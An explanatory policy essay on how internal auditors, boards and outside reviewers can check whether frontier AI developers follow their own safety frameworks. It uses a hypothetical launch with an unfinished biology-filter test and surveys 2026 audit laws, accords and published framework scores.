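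Average response times can hide delays in the cases that matter most. Suppose Heron's developer received 24 reports in a year and took a median of 12 days to resolve them. If the three that named an executive took 95, 120 and 160 days, the median would barely reflect those delays. The auditor should therefore give the board separate figures for reports about senior people.

A reporting channel that receives few reports raises the same doubts as an empty exception register, and auditors can use exit interviews to test whether the channel's log is complete. Suppose 30 departing employees mention nine concerns about launches, and the log contains only four of them. The auditor would ask why the other five are missing. Some people may have told a manager who did nothing, some may not have known about the channel, and others may have been afraid to use it. Someone outside the departing employee's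 management line should hold the interview and ask about particular launches as well as the reasons for leaving.

Departing staff may also have signed agreements that discourage them from answering. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could have penalised workers who raised concerns with federal regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They also alleged that the agreements made staff waive the right to federal whistleblower awards. OpenAI said that its policy protected such disclosures and that it had removed non-disparagement terms, which forbid criticism of the company, from its departure process.

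An auditor should check the signed agreements as well as the current template, since a company can change the template without releasing people who signed the old one. The auditor should also check equity documents and contractors' agreements, and look in all of them for any duty to notify the company before speaking to a regulator. This check should come before the exit interviews, because a leaver who could lose shares for criticising the company may not tell the interviewer about problems with a launch.

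## When must internal audit take an unacceptable risk over management's head?

Internal auditors have a written rule for cases where an audit chief confirms a tip about a launch and the executives reply that they know about the fault and will go ahead anyway. At WorldCom, Cynthia Cooper went over the finance chief's head to the chair of the board's audit committee. Few AI developers have published evidence that they employ someone who could apply the rule to a safety review.

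### The rule

Standard 11.5 of the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) applies when the head of internal audit concludes that management has accepted more risk than the company's *risk appetite* or *risk tolerance* allows. Both terms mean, roughly, how much risk the company has decided to take.

The audit chief should first try to agree on a new plan with the manager responsible for the risk. If that fails, the audit chief must discuss the matter with senior management. If senior management does not resolve it, the audit chief must take it to the board, which decides what to do. The Institute of Internal Auditors states that resolving the risk is not the audit chief's responsibility. The audit chief therefore cannot stop a launch or accept a risk on the company's behalf, and an auditor who made such decisions would later have to audit them.

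Whether internal audit must go over management's head depends on the size of the risk, whereas the test for a legitimate overrule concerns how the decision was made. A chief executive who overrules the reviewers openly, with every record in order, may still have accepted too much risk. Releasing a harmless update without the required review may not exceed the risk limit, although the auditor would still report the bypass.

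Management can also accept a risk without deciding to. Under the institute's guidance, an audit chief may conclude this has happened when managers make too little progress on a repair they promised. In the earlier example of 40 launches, one filter fault stayed open for 260 days under a 60-day waiver. Nobody had agreed to 260 days, but an audit chief could reasonably treat the fourth renewal as acceptance.

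### The company has to state its limit

The rule replaced the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Standard 2600*, which covered any risk that "may be unacceptable to the organization". The 2024 wording refers to the company's own risk appetite or tolerance, so an executive whose company never set a limit can now argue that no limit was exceeded. The audit chief can still rely on professional judgement and on what the directors have said they would accept, but a written limit is easier to defend.

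A safety framework can set a limit on acceptable risk by pairing a capability threshold with safeguards, for example by requiring a particular filter on any model rated High in biology. The threshold alone does not limit risk, because it only describes what a model can do. If executives release a High-rated model without the filter, they have accepted more risk than the framework allows, and the audit chief does not have to estimate the probability of an attack.

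Most published frameworks are too vague for an internal auditor to determine whether a risk is unacceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. xAI named a level of harm, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain attacks, but no developer combined the severity of a harm with its probability. Without a probability, an auditor cannot tell whether a one-in-a-million chance of that much harm is over the limit. The paper's example of a complete limit is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage.

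It is best to clarify a vague risk limit before a launch depends on it. The audit chief can ask the board's safety committee to decide hypothetical cases, such as a launch with one test unfinished or a filter fault that only three employees know about, and record the decisions in the minutes. If a real launch comes first, the audit chief can compare it with the company's past decisions. The audit chief should then acknowledge in the report to the board that the framework does not settle the question and that the executives have settled it themselves.

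### A launch with an unfinished test

Heron's developer has a clearer framework than most. It requires that fewer than 2% of expert attacks get past the biology filter, and testers must show this by running 150 attacks without a success. If 2% of attacks worked, all 150 would fail less than 5% of the time.

Heron 2 is due for release on Thursday, 1 October. By 24 September the testers have run 60 attacks, and none has worked. The specialists who design the attacks are away until 5 October and need six working days for the remaining 90, so they will finish on 12 October. The chief executive approves the launch anyway, records a waiver, sets a deadline of 15 October for the test, and copies her memo to the board's safety committee. The framework allows her to grant waivers, so this is an open overrule.

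The audit chief finds the waiver in the exception register the next day. Even a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, according to Gomez and colleagues, so he relies on the testers' log. He asks the head of testing whether anyone else could run the attacks sooner, and nobody can. He then drafts a memo covering the points the institute suggests recording.

| Point to record | Entry for Heron 2 |
|---|---|
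| The risk | More than 2% of expert attacks may get past the biology filter |
| Reason for concern | Testers have run only 60 of the 150 attacks. If 2% of attacks worked, all 60 would still fail about 30% of the time |
| Management's reason for going ahead | The first 60 attacks found nothing, staff will read suspicious conversations about biology, and the company has announced the date |
| Who accepted the risk | The chief executive, on 24 September |
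| Date of discussion | 28 September |

The 30% matters most, because 60 failed attacks sound more reassuring than they are.

The institute's steps rely on someone senior to correct the manager who took the risk. Here that manager is the chief executive, so the discussion with her on 28 September is the only step before the board. She could resolve the matter by postponing the launch, or by switching off Heron 2's answers about biology until the test is finished. She could also show the audit chief something he did not know, such as an outside laboratory's results from 90 more attacks on the same version.

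Instead she argues that a serious attack in the eleven days before the test ends is very unlikely. The audit chief thinks she is probably right. But to take the risk over her head, he only has to believe that the launch exceeds the limit the company set, not that it will cause harm, and she has not offered to bring it back within that limit.

### The report to the board committee

The institute sets no deadline for going to the board, but suggests that the audit chief and the directors agree on timing and reporting lines in advance. The committee at Heron's developer has promised to hear any launch dispute within a day. On 29 September the audit chief sends the committee a single page and copies the chief executive so that she can correct any factual errors.

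The directors already have the chief executive's memo, but she did not ask them to decide anything in it. The audit chief's page ends with the question of whether the committee accepts a launch on 1 October before the testers have shown that the filter meets the 2% limit. The next day the committee hears from the chief executive, then from the audit chief without her in the room. The safety panel's chair attends to answer technical questions.

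If the directors side with the chief executive, Standard 11.5 requires nothing more of the audit chief, because people with the authority to decide have done so with accurate information. The launch is not a bypass. He checks that the minutes record the vote and the reasons, and later that the testers met their deadline. If one of the remaining 90 attacks succeeds, he should go back to the committee, because it relied on clean test results. If he discovers a significant error in his own report, the institute requires him to promptly send a correction to everyone who received it.

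If the committee accepts an unfinished test at each of the next three launches, the company no longer has a 2% limit in practice, and the audit chief should ask the board to change the framework openly. Directors cannot waive SB 53, so if the published framework did not allow waivers, their vote would not make the launch lawful in California. Before the directors vote, the company's lawyers should settle whether the framework allowed waivers.

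### Who would receive such a report now

At OpenAI, the report would go to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation. For a European launch, it would also go to the directors of OpenAI Ireland. At Anthropic, it would go to the board. Anthropic's audit chief would also have good reason to copy the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report. Standard 11.5 mentions only the board, so Anthropic would have to write copying the Trust into its own procedures.

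At other developers, the recipient of the report is less clear. Naver's board or its risk management committee makes the final decision on a risky model, so an audit chief could be appealing to the people who had accepted the risk. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, has a Frontier AI Governance Board, but Stelling and colleagues list its members as the general counsel and three other managers, so a report to it would stay within management. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework no longer names the company's councils and refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

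A voluntary accord on controls and audits may make it clearer when internal audit must take a risk over management's head. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to designate an "independent committee of the board of directors" to receive reports from internal and external auditors, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The companies also agreed to have an internal team check that their controls work.

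That team may not be internal audit in the institute's sense. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the team is also expected to make sure that someone fixes the problems it finds. If its members direct the repairs, they will later be checking their own work. A company could avoid this by leaving repairs to the operating teams and having the internal team only confirm them.

### Who would send it

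Stelling and colleagues also scored what each framework promised on internal audit and on oversight by a board committee.

| Developer | Internal audit | Board committee | What the framework promised on internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% or less | The framework falls under the company's general governance, including independent internal audit |
| G42 | 25% | 10% or less | Independent internal audits of compliance |
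| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | Internal compliance reviews, but no named audit function |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% or less | A governance review, with no named reviewer |
| xAI | 10% | 10% or less | Regular reviews of its own compliance, without an independent auditor |
| OpenAI | 0% | 90% | Nothing |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | Nothing |
| Meta, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic, Cohere | 0% | 10% or less | Nothing |

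Escalation needs an auditor to send the report and directors to receive it. OpenAI and Naver had the best-documented board committees but no internal audit, while Microsoft had the clearest promise of internal audit but hardly any documented board oversight. No developer scored above 25% on both internal audit and board oversight.

These scores measure published promises and depend on the scorers' judgement. Amazon and Meta almost certainly have internal auditors for their accounts, and those auditors may examine model releases even if the companies' frameworks don't mention it. Even Microsoft's score is uncertain evidence, because its framework is unclear about whether the auditors would assess AI risks or only check that staff followed procedures. Anthropic's scores are based on an older version of its policy.

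OpenAI's later Frontier Governance Framework describes "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether the company follows it and an assessment of the framework at least once a year, but it does not mention internal audit. If the company's lawyers had approved a loose reading of a rule, they would be badly placed to report that the company had broken that rule.

A small developer can close this gap without an audit department by hiring an outside firm as its internal auditor, since the institute's standards also apply to such firms. Gomez and colleagues recount that the British bank Monzo relied entirely on an outside provider in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024. They favour having at least an audit chief on staff, who can bring in specialists.

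### Does the rule work under pressure?

An audit chief who goes over the chief executive's head may lose the job. The profession's 2017 standards tried to prevent this by giving the board a say in the audit chief's appointment, removal and pay, and by requiring audit chiefs to tell the board about any interference. Those protections depend on the directors' support. In Corporate Compliance Insights' *Whose Risk Is It Anyway*, an internal auditor wrote that one escalation had worked, but that other auditors' committees are sometimes less supportive.

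At a developer whose founder dominates the board, approval of the audit chief's dismissal may be a formality. The company could require the audit committee to hear the audit chief in private before any dismissal takes effect. The hearing would not save the audit chief's job, but the directors could not later claim they had never heard about the risk.

Directors may also lack the knowledge or time to judge a biology filter. NACD's *Five Things Directors Should Know When Working With the Internal Audit Function* (2024), guidance from an American association of company directors, acknowledges that new kinds of risk are adding to boards' workloads, especially those of audit committees. But the directors in the Heron 2 case had to decide whether the company should break its own limit to keep a launch date, and they could do that without knowing how the filter works. Their decision would have been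 much harder if the framework had no numerical limit, because they would then have had to judge the risk itself overnight.

Escalating too often would also use up the directors' patience. The rule partly guards against this because it covers only risks that exceed the company's limit and that management has refused to reduce. Of the ten known departures in the example of 40 launches, an audit chief might take two to the committee: the fault that stayed open for 260 days and the update that let a model run code before half its cybersecurity tests had run.

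The most serious objection is that the escalation ends with the board. Before sending a final audit report outside the company, an audit chief must consult the company's lawyers or senior management as required, unless the law provides otherwise. An audit chief who wanted to warn a regulator about the chief executive might therefore first have to consult lawyers who work for the chief executive. Some caution is sensible, since staff show auditors unfinished test results partly because they expect the results to stay inside the company.

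An audit chief who covers safety reviews may be a covered employee under SB 53. The law would then protect the audit chief for choosing to report, but it does not make reporting part of the job.

This gap matters more at an AI developer than at most companies. When directors accept the risk of a bad investment, most of the loss falls on shareholders, who elected them. If Heron 2 helped someone make a biological weapon, the victims would be people who had no say in the directors' decision. A developer could promise in its framework to tell a regulator before launch whenever its board accepts a risk above the published limit. Google DeepMind similarly aims to inform governments about serious, unmitigated risks, but it would decide for itself whether a risk was that serious.

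## Can outside reviewers find what internal audit cannot?

The main case for outside review is that an audit chief who cannot persuade the directors has no one else to turn to inside the company. An outside reviewer who reported an override by the chief executive might lose a client, but wouldn't have to keep working for the chief executive.

Outside reviewers will usually find less than internal auditors if they have less access. At WorldCom, internal auditors found the fraud, but the outside auditor, which never got access to the computerised ledger, missed it.

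### What public documents allow

Someone with only public documents can check dates, such as whether a system card came out by launch day, and wording, such as whether a new framework dropped an old promise. Even a very thorough review of this kind can't check more than that. Stelling and colleagues made 780 separate judgements to score twelve frameworks, but every judgement concerned what the companies had promised, so a developer that published an excellent framework and ignored it would score well.

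They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. Because of this wording, outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its promise, even when they know what it did.

### A proposal for compliance reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own framework. It separates this from reviewing whether the framework is good enough.

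Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of reviewer and found that none had every skill needed. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to run compliance reviews and protect secrets but know little about frontier AI. Firms that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that an accounting firm lead the review and hire specialists. They describe three levels of ambition for such a review. The last column of the table applies each level to the earlier example of 40 launches, in which launches 29, 36 and 38 were bypasses.

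| Level | Reviewer | Evidence | What the public learns | Bypasses the reviewer could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | A Big Four firm | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | That a review took place | None |
| More ambitious | The same, with a model-testing firm | Also internal reports, approval emails, request tickets and staff interviews | The overall result | Probably 29 and 38 |
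| Comprehensive | The same, with several kinds of specialist | Also working messages, system logs and test results | A summary report | All three |

The minimalist reviewer would be misled. The board minutes in that example record management's assurance that there had been "eight exceptions, all approved", and the reviewer would have no reason to doubt it. The second reviewer could learn about launch 29 by interviewing the panel's chair, who remembered the phone call about a shorter review, and could catch launch 38 by comparing the exception's approval date with the launch date. Only the storage records would show that engineers trained the model further after the tests for launch 36. Homewood and colleagues think the first two levels are within reach for a leading developer's first review.

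The reviewer also has to turn the framework into criteria that can be graded. The easiest way is to grade each promise as written, for instance as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant, but grades for vague promises are open to dispute. Homewood and colleagues prefer to break each promise into *controls* that a reviewer can assess with a yes or no. For a promise to keep a safety case accurate after release, one control might be a meeting after each launch to check the safety case. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls, though checking every launch is still better than checking a sample of launches.

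A third option grades each process on a five-step maturity scale, from improvised to fully optimised. Homewood and colleagues think this is probably more than a compliance review needs, since such a review only has to establish whether the company kept its promise.

The proposal is weakest on what happens after a bad result. At the two higher levels, the company would delay certain launches until it had fixed problems in key areas. But Homewood and colleagues let the company choose which findings it agrees with, so an executive who had overridden a review could also reject the finding about the override. A company could close this gap by having the directors on its safety committee make that choice.

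### What reviewers may see under the current rules

By December 2026 several laws, pledges and policies provided for outside review, but few of them settled what the reviewer could open.

| Arrangement | Status | Exception register and approval records | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Law, with audits from 2028 | Probably, if the audit reasonably needs them | No stated right to interviews |
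| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed, and SB 813 is voluntary | Whatever the developer agrees to | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| EU code of practice | In use by its signatories | The AI Office can ask for them, but the code's outside evaluators test models | No stated role in checking approvals |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No reported right | No reported right |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI | Depends on the terms | Regular contact is likely |
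| Anthropic's review of Risk Reports | Company policy, under certain conditions | Only what the report contains | Answers to follow-up questions |
| Anthropic's yearly procedural review | Company policy | Not specified | Not specified |

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require independent audits, when its governor signed SB 315, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Developers must follow their own published frameworks from the same date, so the first auditors will have little reason to examine how companies approved launches before then.

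The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. These should include approval records and exception registers, since nobody could otherwise tell whether a company followed its release rules. But the act does not mention interviews, and "materials" probably doesn't include people. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation and the reason for it. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. That assessment could reveal that executives routinely bypass a safety panel. However, the report might omit an approved waiver, because a launch that uses a waiver the framework allows does not deviate from the framework.

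The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send the same version to the state. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted text. The act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators may have expected officials to obtain them sometimes. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

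A federal law could replace the Illinois audit if the state judged the federal requirements at least substantially equivalent. Two members of Congress have released a discussion draft that includes independent audits.

California chose a voluntary system. Senator McNerney's office describes SB 813, which he wrote, as a flexible framework for "Independent Verification Organizations" that assess AI models. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. These measures could help a developer or its board find a credible reviewer. They would do little to stop a chief executive from hiding an override, because the executive could choose not to hire a reviewer.

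The EU code gives outside evaluators the job of testing models. Homewood and colleagues note that the code's third draft recommended that companies assess for themselves whether they keep to their frameworks. The European Commission has a stronger power under the AI Act, which lets it demand documents from a developer. It could use that power to request an exception register, but it would first need a reason to ask.

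Under the White House accord, an external auditor would report to a committee of independent directors, but press accounts do not mention a right for the auditor to see particular records. If a company refused to show the auditor its approval log, the auditor could tell the directors, but they might not insist that the company release it.

Embedded evaluators would work inside the company. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. An evaluator present on launch day might notice a missing approval that an annual auditor would find months later. But evaluators hired to test models may never look at approvals unless their terms require it, and those who work with the release team every day may find it harder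 to report its members.

Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of review. In one, outside reviewers judge the reasoning in a Risk Report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request such a review, and Anthropic must commission one if the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Reviewers receive a nearly complete text and have 30 days to comment publicly. They may also publish concerns about how Anthropic treated them during the review, so the company could face public criticism if it refused to answer their questions.

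By then, though, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust see the report.

The yearly procedural review is closer to what Homewood and colleagues proposed, because it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures rather than whether its decisions were good. The policy does not specify what the reviewer may read or whether anyone will publish the result.

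### The access needed to test dates and registers

An outside reviewer who wanted to repeat the earlier tests on dates and exceptions would need:

1. the deployment logs and billing data, read directly, to build a list of launches without relying on the release team
2. the original times in the approval system and the logs of test runs
3. the hashes of the tested and released copies of each model, with the storage records that connect them
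4. the exception register, including earlier versions of each entry and refused requests
5. every version of the framework, with any written interpretations
6. work messages from the weeks around selected launches
7. private interviews with testers, approvers and people who have left
8. permission to contact outside laboratories and partners, whose records the company cannot edit.

Outside reviewers do not need model weights because they can compare hashes and approval times without learning how the developer built the model. The developer can therefore withhold its most valuable secrets, although logs and messages still contain plenty that a rival or a spy would want.

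The Illinois act could make some of this work impractical because it lets a developer require the auditor to read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The 40 launches in the example have up to 320 dates, which nobody can reconcile from memory. An on-site computer in a locked room would solve this, and the auditor could keep hashes of the files to prove what they contained. If the developer refused, the auditor could say so in the report, which must describe the audit's method and the kind of information reviewed.

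### Objections to outside review

The most obvious objection to outside review is security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Banks and cloud providers still regularly let outsiders review their security. The usual precautions include logging every file a reviewer opens, splitting sensitive work between people, and vetting reviewers as if they were employees.

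Confidentiality is harder to settle, because a summary that protects secrets may also hide failures. Hiring a law firm makes this problem worse. Homewood and colleagues count legal privilege, which can keep a lawyer's findings out of court, as an advantage of using a law firm. Privilege benefits the company, but it would also let the company keep a finding of management override from the public.

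Staff may also hold back from outside reviewers. Some fear retaliation, and some may worry that talking would break a confidentiality agreement. Latham & Watkins describe the Illinois whistleblower rules as protecting disclosures to the state agency or other authorities, so a tester who spoke only to a private auditor might not be protected. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous interviews and a clear explanation from management of what staff may say.

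The company also pays the reviewer, who may be reluctant to lose a client. An Illinois act prohibits payments that depend on the result of the review and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. The act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a reviewer that also sells model tests to the company has one.

Excluding reviewers who sell a company other services could rule out the people who know most about frontier AI. Homewood and colleagues warn against such reviewers, including those who sell model evaluations, yet they also recommend adding a model-testing firm to the team. Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to qualify at first under the Illinois requirements, since financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI specialists may lack audit experience or independence. A developer that dismissed a strict auditor might then struggle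 to replace it, but an auditor with only three or four possible clients would have a strong incentive to please them.

The American measures all leave the choice of auditor to the company. At listed American companies, the board's audit committee hires the financial auditor, which at least keeps the decision from the chief executive. Similarly, the Trust must approve the reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

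Outside review requires staff time as well as fees, and some of the cost is the same for a small developer as for a large one. An internal review beforehand can lower the total cost by finding the simple problems first. Partly for this reason, Homewood and colleagues see internal and outside reviewers as complements.

### Has anyone published a compliance review?

No frontier developer appears to have published an outside review of its compliance with its own safety framework by early December 2026, although Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews by 2025. Outside certification exists for other matters. Anthropic, for example, is certified under ISO 27001, an information security standard that does not involve checking who approved a model's release.

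The closest public document is Anthropic's October 2024 account of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic admitted to late evaluations, weak test methods, a missing safety margin, and replacing the tasks its policy named for testing a model's autonomy without updating the policy. It thought the new tasks were better, and concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk. An outside reviewer could have asked whether there were other lapses.

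Illinois may produce the first published outside review, because developers will have to post at least a redacted copy of each audit on their websites.
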